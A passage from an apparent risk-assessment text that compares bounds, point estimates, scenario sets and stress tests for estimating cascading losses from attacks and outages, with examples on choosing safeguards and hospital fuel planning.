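| Stress test | Total loss after companies have reacted to one another | Sets a severity instead | Slow, and covers few scenarios |

The lower bound counts only direct losses, and the upper bound assumes that manufacturers recapture nothing. The model fails at both bounds if a company's limit is $5 million a year and passes at both if the limit is $100 million. The company needs a better estimate of the cascade only if its limit falls between $6 million and $60 million. Bounds are therefore a good place to start, though the assessor should repeat the calculation with higher and lower attack rates.

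Point estimates are most useful for comparing safeguards. One safeguard might prevent half of the added attacks, saving $10 million a year, while another might shorten the outage from four days to three, saving $15 million a year. If they cost the same, the company should choose the second. Neither figure helps a hospital much in deciding how much diesel to store. The hospital needs the scenario set to know how long the power might be off, and a stress test to find out who else depends on the same fuel supplier.
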